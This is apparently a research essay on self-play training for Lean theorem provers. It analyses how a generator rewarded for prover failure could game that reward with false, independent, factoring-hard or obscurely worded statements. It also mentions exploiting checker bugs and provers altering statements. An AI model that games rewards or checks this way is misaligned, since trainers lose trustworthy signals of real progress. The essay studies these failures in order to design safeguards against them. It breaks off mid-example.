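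False existence claims are harder still to disprove, because their negations are universal. Consider the claim that there are positive whole numbers a, b and c and an exponent n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A generator can write this in one line, but to refute it, a prover has to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof runs to well over a hundred pages. Trying values cannot refute the claim, because infinitely many cases always remain. Many false existence claims are easy to refute, such as the claim that some whole number has a square of −1, but the prover still needs a general argument.

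A generator can produce false statements that survive attempted disproof without drawing on famous conjectures. For example, the claim that every natural number n satisfies n² + 1,000,000 > 2,000n is false only at n = 1,000. Quickcheck and Plausible would probably miss this exception because they usually test small values. A prover that rewrites the claim as (n − 1,000)² > 0 would find it immediately, so a generator rewarded for undecided statements would have to hide the exception in a more complicated expression.

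### What the generator learns from an imperfect check

In the earlier example, the first prover left 600 conjectures undecided, 500 of them false. A check that catches 90% of the false ones removes 450. This leaves 150 undecided conjectures, 50 of them false, so the false share falls from 83% to 33%.

The better prover leaves only 20 true conjectures unproved, so the 50 false ones that the same check misses make up 71% of the remaining 70. To bring the false share back to a third, the check would have to catch 98% of the false conjectures. The disprover therefore has to improve along with the prover, or false conjectures will again outnumber true ones among those that remain.

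This arithmetic describes a single batch. Suppose now that the generator still earns a reward of 1 for every undecided conjecture and nothing for the rest, and that each new batch copies the rewarded conjectures in proportion. Let c be the share of false conjectures that the check refutes and q, as before, the share of true ones that the prover proves. Each round then multiplies the ratio of false to true conjectures by

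(1 − c) / (1 − q).

The ratio of false to true conjectures falls if c is greater than q and rises if c is smaller. With q = 80% and c = 90%, it halves each round. But the 50 false conjectures that survive the check are not a random sample of false conjectures. They may have huge counterexamples, or they may be existence claims. If the generator learns to write only those kinds of false conjecture after the first round, the check catches none of them, and the ratio grows fivefold each round.

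| Batch | False share if the check still catches 90% | False share if the generator learns the kinds that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 4 | 11% | 93% |

Real training is slower, and a generator will probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. The figures still show that a catch rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate in later rounds. Researchers would have to measure it again on the current generator's conjectures, preferably with a stronger prover than the one used in training.

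No published experiment in formal mathematics has shown a generator learning to evade a negation check in this way. STP, SGS and GAR give no reward for a statement without an accepted proof, so they would not reveal this behavior.

### Training the disprover and withholding payment

One reply is to train the disprover too. Each successful disproof then makes similar ones more likely, just as with proofs. False conjectures that the disprover can learn to refute eventually stop earning the generator a reward, so its advantage from them is temporary rather than permanent. DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof both trained on disproofs, and *Learning to Disprove* (2026) is about formal counterexample generation by language models.

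The same model can prove and disprove conjectures, because a disproof in Lean is a proof of the negated statement. But a model trained only on theorems may be poor at disproof, since most of those theorems are universal and give it little practice in finding unusual numbers or matrices as counterexamples. The false conjectures provide that practice. In the example, the first check yields 450 disproofs in addition to the 400 proofs.

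But the disprover, like the prover, learns nothing from statements it always fails on. The generator can keep being rewarded for these, whether they are false existence claims or universal claims with a single counterexample that is hard to find. Training the disprover therefore reduces the number of false statements that earn the generator a reward, but does not eliminate them.

The other solution is to reward the generator only for decided statements. The prover makes k attempts at the statement and k at its correct negation. Let d be the solve rate of whichever side has accepted proofs, or 0 if neither does; at most one side can have them. The generator receives 1 − d if d is above 0, and nothing otherwise. This extends the solve-rate floor to disproofs. The 150 undecided conjectures receive no reward, and the 50 surviving false ones lose all their advantage.

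This rule is the more reliable of the two because it doesn't depend on the disprover catching every false statement. However, it also gives no reward for the 100 true theorems that the prover failed to prove, which include the hardest ones in the batch. More attempts would recover some of them but would take more computation.

The rule also doesn't favor true statements. Of the 850 decided conjectures in the example, 450 are false, and any of them can earn a high reward if the prover rarely disproves it. A generator can earn 0.875 by writing a statement with a single counterexample that only one attempt in eight finds. The successful attempt gives the prover valid training data, but the prover may learn little more than how to find this generator's counterexamples. If the target problems are theorems to prove, a designer may prefer to train the prover on disproofs but reward the generator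 only for proved statements.

Training the disprover can help only if a disproof exists. An independent statement has none, so it would survive every negation check, however good the disprover became.

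## Statements that can be neither proved nor disproved

Only consistent axioms can leave a statement independent, with neither a proof nor a disproof, because inconsistent axioms prove everything.

A statement is independent only relative to particular axioms. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is about certain sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always come back down to 0. It is independent of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, but it can be proved in set theory. Any independent statement becomes provable if someone adds it to the axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

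Goldbach's conjecture is an open problem. Nobody has proved or disproved it, but someone may still do so from the axioms that mathematicians already use. If it were independent of those axioms, no proof or disproof from them would exist.

Logicians also call a whole class of questions "undecidable" when no single program answers all of them correctly. One example is the class of questions about whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Many of these questions are easy, such as the one for x² + y² = 3, which has no such solution, but no program answers the question for every equation. A single statement can't be undecidable in this sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct.

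### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with J. Barkley Rosser's improvement of 1936, shows that a formal system has independent statements whenever it meets three conditions:

- A program can recognize the axioms and check each step of a proof.
- The axioms are consistent.
- The system can carry out some elementary arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about 0, "the next number", addition and multiplication are enough.

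Lean meets these conditions if it is consistent. Adding an independent statement as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system, if consistent, meets the same conditions and has independent statements of its own.

For any such system that proves no false existence claims about numbers, there is also a polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution, although the system can neither prove nor disprove this. Any independent claim that every whole number has a property that a program can check is likewise true, because if it were false, the system could disprove it by checking a counterexample.

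The opposite claim, that the equation has a solution, is false in the ordinary sense, although the axioms can't refute it.

### How strong Lean's axioms are

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every object has a type, such as ℕ for the natural numbers or ℤ for the integers. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent statements equal, the second lets users treat related objects as equal, and the third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any nonempty type.

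Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, compares this logic with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Its abstract, reproduced in *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025), states that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove that one exists. No weaker assumption would do, because Lean can construct models of ZFC with any finite number of these cardinals.

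But two systems can prove different theorems even if each is consistent if and only if the other is. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* gives the example of ZFC and ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The paper therefore also proves that a sentence of second-order arithmetic, a language about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The twin prime conjecture is one such sentence, so if it were independent of that set theory, it would also be independent of Lean.

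These results concern a mathematical description of Lean, and the program has changed since 2019. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro warns that his consistency proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, although other work covers some of the new features.

### From the continuum hypothesis to an arbitrary choice

Independent statements range from famous problems to questions of no mathematical interest. Here are three, each of which takes one line of Lean:

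```lean
example : Cardinal.continuum = Cardinal.aleph 1 := sorry
example : ℕ = ℤ := sorry
example : Classical.choice (⟨1⟩ : Nonempty ℕ) = 0 := sorry
```

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, used Lean to check a proof that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the ZFC axioms. The proof uses models, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. Anything provable from the axioms holds in every model, so a model in which the hypothesis fails shows that it can't be proved, and a model in which it holds shows that it can't be disproved. Han and van Doorn built both kinds of model using a technique called forcing.

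Their theorem is about ZFC, and they used Lean only to check the proof. In *Set theory*, a discussion that Paz started in 2024 on the Lean community's forum, Carneiro explains that the hypothesis is also independent of Lean's own axioms. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem doesn't establish this, because the hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers and can't be stated in their language.

The middle line is the statement that ℕ and ℤ are the same type. This is stronger than saying they have the same size, which Lean can easily prove. Lean can also prove that two types of different sizes are different. But when two types have the same size, the axioms often don't determine whether they are identical. In the discussion with Paz, Carneiro gives ℕ = ℤ as an example of an independent statement.

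In *Inequality of Types*, an earlier discussion started by DayDun (2022), an expert sketches a model that represents each type only by its size, which makes ℕ and ℤ equal. He adds that this model "has not been written down in detail", so the claim that Lean can't prove ℕ ≠ ℤ rests on his sketch. Some equations between types can be proved. For example, the type of natural numbers greater than 0 equals the type of natural numbers other than 0, because the two conditions are equivalent.

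The most trivial example is the statement that a natural number chosen by the axiom of choice is 0. No axiom specifies which number is chosen. Han (2019) asked about this example in *Assumptions about data produced by `classical.choice`*, and Simon Hudon replied that one model can return 0 and another can return 1. The statement is true in the first model and false in the second, so it can be neither proved nor disproved.

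The `1` in `choice ⟨1⟩` only shows that ℕ has an element. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so replacing `⟨1⟩` with `⟨0⟩` makes no difference. Lean can prove that `choice ⟨1⟩` and `choice ⟨0⟩` are the same number, as Yakov Pechersky suggests in a discussion started by Xu (2024), *Is "choice ⟨1⟩" equal to "1"?*, but it cannot prove which number they are.

An independent statement is therefore not necessarily deep. A generator could produce any number of them by replacing the 0 with 1, 2, 3 and so on. It could also make them look like number theory. Let c be the number that choice returns, and consider the claim that c² + c + 41 is prime. The claim is true if c = 0, which gives 41, and false if c = 40, which gives 41². It is independent only because nothing determines c.

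### Searching for a proof and a disproof

A two-sided search can settle every statement that has a proof or a disproof. The program lists all finite texts in order of length and runs the checker on each one to see whether it proves the statement or its negation. It stops when it finds a proof of either. Every proof is a finite text, so the program eventually reaches one if one exists. If the statement is independent, meaning that neither it nor its negation has a proof, the program runs forever.

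This procedure is far too slow for real use, and no program, however fast, can correctly sort all statements into provable, refutable and independent. Such a program would decide which statements are provable. The following argument shows that no program can do that, assuming that Lean never proves that a program halts when it runs forever.

Suppose that a program S always halts and correctly reports whether Lean can prove a given statement. Another program, D, applies S to the statement "D halts", using a standard programming technique to refer to its own code. D then runs forever if S outputs "provable" and halts if S outputs "not provable".

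- If S outputs "provable", D runs forever. Either S is wrong or Lean has proved a false statement.
- If S outputs "not provable", D stops. Lean can then prove that D halts by following its finite run step by step, so S is wrong.

A program can't even list all the independent statements without including others. If it could, running it alongside the two-sided search would eventually place every statement in one of the three groups. Programs can still recognize some independent statements, such as the simple ones about choice.

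Asking for a formal proof of independence is also limited, because Lean can't prove any statement independent of its own axioms without further assumptions. Such a proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove every statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lean can still prove independence from ZFC, as Han and van Doorn did, or prove that a statement is independent of Lean's axioms if those axioms are consistent.

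### Why a fixed budget cannot identify independence

A real prover has to stop at some point. No program can calculate, for every statement length, a limit within which all theorems of that length have a proof. If one could, checking every text up to the limit would decide which statements are provable, which no program can do. So whatever rule a designer uses to set the limit, some theorem has no proof within it.

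Random proof attempts distinguish independent statements from very hard theorems no better than they distinguish false statements from such theorems. If the prover solves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 failures in a row shift the odds toward independence by a factor of only about 2.7. If its success rate is one in a million, the same 1,000 failures leave the odds almost unchanged.

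Current prompts don't ask models to separate independent conjectures from those that are merely too hard. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on research-level conjectures and allows three verdicts: a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". It has no verdict for independence, so an independent conjecture is grouped with the ones that were too hard. Kasaura and colleagues let the prover return an empty answer if it judges a theorem unprovable, but their program records this as an ordinary failure. Recording it this way is sensible, since o3 repeatedly called a true theorem false.

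The h1 prover's instructions, printed in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), forbid it to attempt a disproof merely because a proof seems too hard. It must first have a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation. The same caution should apply to claims of independence, because finding neither a proof nor a disproof is not evidence that the axioms cannot settle the statement.

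### How much this matters in self-play

There appears to be no published report of a generator drifting towards independent statements. Chen and Li discuss drift towards artificially complex theorems, and their mathematical model includes only statements that have proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, mentions in a footnote that independence could in principle make a task unsolvable.

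Independent statements are probably much rarer than false ones at the start of training. An ordinary mistake can make a statement false, as in LeanWorkbook, but independence usually requires something rarer, such as an unspecified choice, a comparison between types or a question about very large infinite sets. Independence is more likely in set theory, topology and the theory of infinite groups than in school competition problems. For example, in 1973 Saharon Shelah showed that the Whitehead problem, a question about infinite groups, is independent of ZFC.

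Independent conjectures could become common in a system that rewards every undecided statement, even if they started out rare. In the earlier simplified model, the prover proves 80% of the true conjectures and the next batch copies the undecided ones. Suppose that one conjecture in 10,000 is independent and the rest are true. With or without a negation check, the ratio of independent to true conjectures grows fivefold each round, so independent ones make up about 61% of the batch after six rounds.

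Real training would be slower, and the generator must first write an independent statement that earns a reward. But the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the problem would not occur, because STP, SGS and GAR don't reward unproved statements, so training with them would not reveal it.

Filtering out direct uses of `Classical.choice` would catch only the simplest cases. Lean's `choose` command, for example, picks an object with a stated property. If it picks a prime greater than 10, Lean can prove that the result is prime and greater than 10, but not that it is 11. Many useful definitions in Mathlib rely on choice, so a filter that rejected every indirect use would discard much ordinary mathematics.

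### Languages without independent statements

A designer can avoid independence completely by restricting the language in which the generator writes statements. Linear arithmetic, also called Presburger arithmetic, allows addition of natural numbers but not multiplication of two variables. With suitable axioms, every statement in this language has a proof or a disproof, and a program can always determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a similar result by Alfred Tarski for real numbers with addition and multiplication, and another for Euclidean geometry.

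In such a language, the training program could label every conjecture true or false without the neural prover. It could then reward the generator for a true conjecture even if all eight proof attempts failed. This would keep the reward for hard theorems and remove it for false statements. Neither a simple failure reward nor a solve-rate floor can do both.

These languages can express much less mathematics. Linear arithmetic can't express "n is prime", so it can't state Goldbach's conjecture. Tarski's language can express the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², and a program can decide it for any stated range of x. But it can't express STP's conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, because the exponent n is a variable. It can express only individual cases, such as n = 2 or n = 3.

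Adding a way to say that a real number is an integer would remove some of these restrictions but bring back incompleteness. Bresolin and Mamino note that the resulting language is as expressive as second-order arithmetic.

Deciding statements can also take a long time. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide a statement of linear arithmetic grows at least doubly exponentially with its length. A decision program is therefore most useful for short conjectures or for the part of a mixed collection that fits the restricted language. Such a program also doesn't prevent the generator from earning a high reward with a true statement that is hard only because it is long and convoluted.

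## Paying only for statements with a known proof

A training program can stop rewarding both false and independent statements by rewarding the generator only when the checker has accepted a proof of its statement. If the axioms are consistent, a false statement has no proof, and an independent statement has none by definition. The program therefore doesn't need a disprover or a way to recognize independence.

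The proof can come from the prover in training, from the generator itself or from a second prover. This choice determines which true statements go unrewarded.

### What the guarantee depends on

An accepted proof shows that a statement is neither false nor independent of the axioms, provided that the checker is sound and the axioms are true. A checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the axioms.

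First, the axioms must be consistent, since inconsistent ones prove false statements too.

Second, the checker must have no bug that makes it accept an invalid proof. Such a bug matters more in self-play than in ordinary use, because the prover makes millions of attempts and training reinforces whatever passes. Normally the generator gains when the prover fails, but both gain from a bug. The prover gets credit for "proving" a false statement, and the generator earns a high reward as long as the exploit works only occasionally. Rechecking accepted proofs with a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

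The program must also confirm that the proof uses only the standard axioms and that the prover has not changed the statement, which GAR's provers often did.

Statements with contradictory assumptions still get through, and if the contradiction is hard to find, they can earn the generator a high reward.

### The solve-rate floor

The cheapest version is the solve-rate floor, which uses the prover's own attempts. STP, SGS and GAR all apply one in some form.

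The drawback is sampling error. If the prover has a 0.05 chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, all 8 attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66. With 32 attempts, the probability is still 0.19. An 8-attempt floor therefore gives no reward about two times in three for a hard theorem that the prover can prove, which is the kind the generator is meant to write.

The effect on the average reward is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of a proof in one attempt and k the number of attempts. Without the floor, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. The floor removes the reward of 1 in the cases where every attempt fails, which have probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average reward is therefore

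(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of a proof in one attempt | All 8 attempts fail | Average reward, k = 8 | All 32 attempts fail | Average reward, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false or independent) | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 | 72% | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.29 | 19% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.01% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.50 | almost never | 0.50 |

With 8 attempts, a theorem that the prover proves half the time gets a higher average reward than one it proves once in 20 attempts. The average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26, so the floor steers the generator away from the hardest theorems, even though 1 − s is highest for them. With 32 attempts, the peak moves down to about 0.11, but sampling takes four times as much compute. To have a 95% chance of at least one proof, the prover needs 59 attempts if each has a 5% chance of success and 299 if each has a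 1% chance.

How training handles the unproved statements also matters. *CompassPlay* leaves them out of the generator's update in its Lean experiments, but in its coding experiments, tasks that the solver always fails incur a fixed penalty. A penalty discourages impossible tasks more strongly, but it also discourages hard, solvable tasks that the solver happened to miss.

### Tasks that the generator has already completed

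The generator can supply its own proof of a statement, called a witness proof, which the checker can verify before the prover starts. A valid witness proof shows that the statement is provable, so the training program can give the generator the full reward of 1 − s even when every prover attempt fails (s = 0).

The idea has a precedent in robotics and games. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin et al., 2017) trains two policies, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same agent. Alice sets a task by doing it. In the "repeat" version, Alice moves from a starting state to another state and stops, the environment resets, and Bob has to reach the same final state, which Alice's path has shown to be possible.

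In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return to the beginning. Alice's path doesn't prove that Bob's task is possible, because a route out doesn't guarantee a route back. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limited this version to environments that are reversible or nearly so. They used only the repeat version for a car that has to climb out of a valley, because coasting down is far easier than climbing up.

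Leaving out a scaling factor, Alice's reward is

max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A is the number of steps Alice takes and t_B the number Bob takes. If Bob fails, t_B is the total time limit minus t_A. Suppose the limit is 80 steps. If Alice sets a 10-step task and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60. For a 30-step task that Bob fails, Alice earns only 20, and from 40 steps on, nothing. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob cannot complete.

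In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks involved no objects at first, then one, and later two or three. This practice helped Bob learn the separate target task much faster. But a witness doesn't ensure variety, and when the agent was a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly set targets in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out that the reward favors the single hardest task over a range of hard ones.

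Nagashima proposed a similar arrangement for theorem proving in 2019. Two versions of a prover each work on the target conjecture and keep the subgoals they prove. Each then tries to prove the other's subgoals, all of which have known proofs. The prover that gains more value from the other's subgoals wins, and the next round starts from modified copies of the winner. The proposal did not include an experiment.

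### Building theorems forward from known ones

A generator can also build a proof first and use whatever the proof establishes as the statement. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) does this in Metamath, a formal language whose only inference rule is to replace variables with expressions. Its generator, MetaGen, picks a known theorem, substitutes expressions for its variables and attaches existing proofs to its assumptions. For instance, MetaGen can start from a proof that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1. Attaching a proof that x³ > 0 implies x > 0 then gives a proof that x³ > 0 and x² = 1 imply x = 1.

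Every statement built this way has a proof, but unrestricted substitution can still produce vacuous theorems, for example by turning the assumption A = B into 1 = 2. To prevent this, MetaGen accepts a new assumption only if the same expression already appears in an existing proof.

Wang and Deng tested a prover on 2,720 theorems from Metamath's main library. Trained on 21,786 human proofs, it proved 557 of them. Adding 10 million theorems generated by MetaGen raised this to 600, while adding theorems from a generator that chose its steps at random raised it to 565. The gain was modest for so many extra theorems. The experiment doesn't test a reward for prover failure, because MetaGen learned to imitate human mathematics and received no reward when the prover failed.

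The method also works in Lean. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) describes a program that produced 4.7 million theorems by collecting intermediate goals that some sequence of tactics proves. However, a generator that works forward can produce only statements that its rules derive. The generator in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) starts from the axioms of a field such as geometry and cannot produce a theorem whose conclusion needs more than one clause, the basic unit of its logic.

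### Regret and the second solver

The known proof can also come from a second prover. The generator's reward is then the second prover's success minus the first's, a quantity called regret. If a statement is false or independent of the axioms, both provers fail and the reward is zero.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced this reward in a system called PAIRED. Its generator, the adversary, builds a maze on a grid by placing the agent, a goal and up to 50 blocks of wall. Two agents then try to reach the goal. The protagonist is the one the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is the adversary's ally. Both attempt each maze several times, and the adversary's reward is

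regret ≈ (antagonist's best score) − (protagonist's average score).

The antagonist also trains to increase this difference, while the protagonist trains to reduce it.

For comparison, the researchers removed the antagonist and rewarded the adversary only for lowering the protagonist's score. This minimax adversary had an incentive to make mazes with unreachable goals, and the researchers show one. The protagonist never learned to solve longer mazes than an agent trained on randomly placed walls could. When the adversary was rewarded for regret instead, the mazes started simple and gradually became longer, and so did the ones the protagonist could solve.

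The researchers also tested the trained agents on mazes designed by a person, with 50 trials for each method:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random walls | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

The difference was clearer with a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and the researchers raised its maximum strength over the first 300 rounds. Once the minimax adversary was strong enough to make the task impossible, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret adversary had the same strength but kept the task feasible. This is direct evidence that a generator rewarded only for failure can settle on impossible tasks, although in robotics rather than mathematics.

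### What regret would need in theorem proving

The second prover would have to be better than the first. Let q be its chance of proving a statement in one attempt, and let each prover make k attempts. Its best mark is 1 unless all its attempts fail, so PAIRED's formula gives an average reward of

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ − p.

If the two provers are equally good, q equals p and the average reward is the same as under the solve-rate floor, so the second prover doubles the sampling without changing the average incentive. But if the first prover proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and the second once in 5, then with 8 attempts each, the average reward is 0.007 under the floor and 0.83 under regret.

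The second prover could be a larger model, or the same model with more time or with useful lemmas in its prompt. The generator still gets no reward for theorems that the second prover can't prove, so regret still loses hard theorems, but only above a higher level of difficulty.

The generator must also write some provable statements at the start. Dennis and colleagues tried having the adversary build mazes by going through the grid square by square. The mazes that agents solved then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual method. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary made mostly impossible mazes this way, so neither agent could learn and the adversary got no guidance from the regret. A language model already trained on a lot of mathematics is less likely to have this problem, as STP's many provable conjectures suggest.

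Finally, agents in PAIRED score more by reaching the goal sooner, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. A proof checker gives only 0 or 1, so a designer who wanted the same preference for easy steps would have to add a bonus for efficient proofs.

### A witness that is easy to make and hard to find

A known proof shows that a statement is provable, but not that it is hard for a good reason. Wang and Deng note that their generator "has a much easier task than the prover" because it can pick any theorem to prove, while the prover must prove a given one. A generator rewarded for prover failure can exploit this difference.

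Suppose the generator multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get N, and then states that N has two factors greater than 1. The witness is p and q, and the checker only has to multiply them. The prover is given only N and seemingly has to factor it.

As it stands, though, the statement is easier to prove than it looks, because proving it only requires showing that N is not prime, which the prover can do without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if N were an odd prime, 2 raised to the power N − 1 would leave remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 8,633, the remainder is 7,020, so N is not prime and must have two factors greater than 1. This calculation is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

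The generator can close this route by limiting the size of the factor. Let p be the smaller prime and choose a bound B that is at least p but less than the square root of N. The new statement is that N has a factor greater than 1 and no greater than B. For 8,633 = 89 × 97, the square root is about 92.9, and B can be 90:

```lean
theorem small_factor : ∃ d : ℕ, 1 < d ∧ d ≤ 90 ∧ d ∣ 8633 :=
  ⟨89, by norm_num⟩
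```

Knowing that 8,633 is not prime no longer helps, because that guarantees only a factor of at most 92. The prover can try every candidate for a four-digit number, but when N has several hundred digits, there is no known practical way to prove the statement without in effect factoring N. The generator can make a 250-digit product of two primes in a fraction of a second. When a team factored one such number, RSA-250, in 2020, the work took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

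If the reward is 1 − s for any statement with a witness, these statements get a reward of 1 every time, however much the prover improves, just as false statements do under the simple failure reward. Training the prover on the witness doesn't help much, because knowing that 89 is a factor of one N doesn't help it find a factor of the next. Penalizing the generator for its own effort, as in Alice's reward, doesn't help either, since the witness takes only one line.

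The solve-rate floor works better here. If the prover never factors N, the generator earns nothing. But the generator can choose smaller primes until the prover finds the factor about once in eight attempts, which earns 0.875. A regret reward is also zero if neither prover can factor N. However, PAIRED trains the second prover as an ally that raises the generator's reward. If the generator keeps reusing a few large primes, the ally can learn to try those first and succeed where the first prover fails. Dennis and colleagues found that versions without a fixed ally performed worse in their mazes, so removing the alliance may also hurt performance.

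### Countdown, where a program can check every answer

As in linear arithmetic, a program can settle every problem in the number game Countdown without help from either model. The player uses arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target. For instance, a player given 26, 4 and 2 can make 44 with (26 − 4) × 2. If the player must use each of four numbers once, there are at most 7,680 expressions, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

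In their 2026 Stanford course report, *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, Allen and Stäblein used this game to train a generator and a solver, each with half a billion parameters. A brute-force search discarded unsolvable problems before they reached the solver. Allen and Stäblein could therefore have rewarded the generator for solvable problems that the solver always failed, but their reward peaked at a solve rate of 0.4 and was zero when the solver always failed.

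Even after training on about 400,000 example problems, the generator wrote only about 20% solvable problems, though nearly all were in the right format. The search discarded the unsolvable ones. One problem, for example, was to make 83 from the numbers 11, 39 and 65, which is impossible.

Removing the unsolvable problems did not produce a better solver. In one run, a programming error left the generator without a reward on 71% of training steps. After Allen and Stäblein fixed it, the generator regularly supplied solvable problems, and the solver's success rate on them rose to around the intended level. The best saved solver from that run solved 45.5% of test problems in one attempt, compared with 54.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. This is weak evidence about self-play in general, because there was only one run per setting, 50 test problems and a very small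 model. It does show that a perfect check for solvability isn't enough to make generated problems useful.

Allen and Stäblein suggest that writing a solvable problem of the right difficulty may be harder than solving one, which seems to contradict Wang and Deng. The difference is that Allen and Stäblein's generator wrote the numbers and the target first, which didn't guarantee that a solution existed. If it had first written an expression such as (26 − 4) × 2 and then calculated the target, every problem would have been solvable.

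## Statements made hard by their form

Even when every rewarded statement has a proof, a generator can earn a high reward by wording an easy fact so obscurely that the prover usually fails to prove it.

### Testing for an easier wording

A researcher can test whether a statement is obfuscated by looking for a short statement with the same content that the same prover can easily prove. If one exists, the original was hard because of its form.

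"The same content" has to mean more than logical equivalence, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2 in this sense, but nobody would call it a wordy version of that sum. The definition therefore has to limit the steps between the two statements. A provable statement T is obfuscated for a given prover if there is a statement T′ that meets three conditions:

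- T′ is short.
- A few simple rewriting steps, from a list fixed in advance, connect T and T′ in both directions.
- The prover's solve rate is much higher on T′ than on T.

The gap between the prover's solve rates on T and T′ shows how much of the failure reward comes from the statement's form. If the prover succeeds in one of eight attempts at T and seven of eight at T′, the reward for T is 0.875, and 0.75 of that comes from its form. The gap depends on the prover, since a model that simplifies every statement first may solve T as often as T′.

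Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* Their rewriting steps came mainly from Mathlib's unconditional equations and equivalences, which work in either direction. A program applied up to two of these steps to each part of a problem, discarded results more complex than the original, and passed the rest to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In several cases the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original wording but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 of its attempts at a new one. The originals came from ordinary problem sets, so a prover can fail 64 times because of wording that nobody meant to be difficult.

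Most rewordings matter much less. The same researchers reworded the 488 problems of miniF2F, a standard collection of mostly competition problems, and used Lean to check that each new version was equivalent to the original. With eight attempts per problem, the prover's success rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7% on one half of the collection and from 78.4% to 71.1% on the other. They had already removed needlessly complicated versions, such as those that replaced 1 with the factorial of 0. A generator rewarded for prover failure would have an incentive to produce such versions, and training would favor the rare wordings that hurt the prover most.

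Finding an easier wording of a conjecture is good evidence of obfuscation, but failing to find one shows little, because an easier wording may be one rewriting step beyond where the search stopped.

Chen and Li define closeness differently in their mathematical model of self-play. They link two theorems only if every prover in a given class solves them at nearly the same rate. T and T′ are therefore not linked, although they express the same fact, so the links alone can't distinguish a badly worded theorem from one with new content.

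### When finding the short form is the mathematics

The line between form and content is not sharp. Consider two versions of a theorem about whole numbers:

```lean
example (n : ℤ) (h : 1 < n) : ¬ Prime (n^4 + 4) := sorry

example (n : ℤ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ¬ Prime ((n^2 + 2*n + 2) * (n^2 - 2*n + 2)) := sorry
```

The second version is easy to prove because both factors are greater than 1, and Lean's algebra tactic `ring` can check in one step that their product is n⁴ + 4. The definition counts the first version as obfuscated for any prover that misses the factorization. But the factorization is the whole idea of the theorem, and few teachers would call the first version badly written.

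Automatic simplification doesn't reliably make such statements easier to prove. Lean's `ring_nf` tactic, which puts algebraic expressions into a standard form, multiplies out the brackets and so turns the easy version into the hard one.

One answer is to count the work of finding T′. The difficulty was in the form if a standard simplifier finds T′ at once, and real if finding T′ takes as much thought as proving T. Many cases fall in between. Real difficulty does not imply depth, though, since finding the small factor in the earlier factoring example takes enormous work but reveals nothing deep.

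### Six kinds of obfuscation

Each of these Lean statements is true and easy, but longer or less direct than it needs to be:

```lean
-- Many claims joined by "and"
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 ∧ 1 + y^2 ≤ (1 + y)^2 ∧ 0 ≤ x * y := sorry

-- Many alternatives joined by "or"
example (n : ℕ) :
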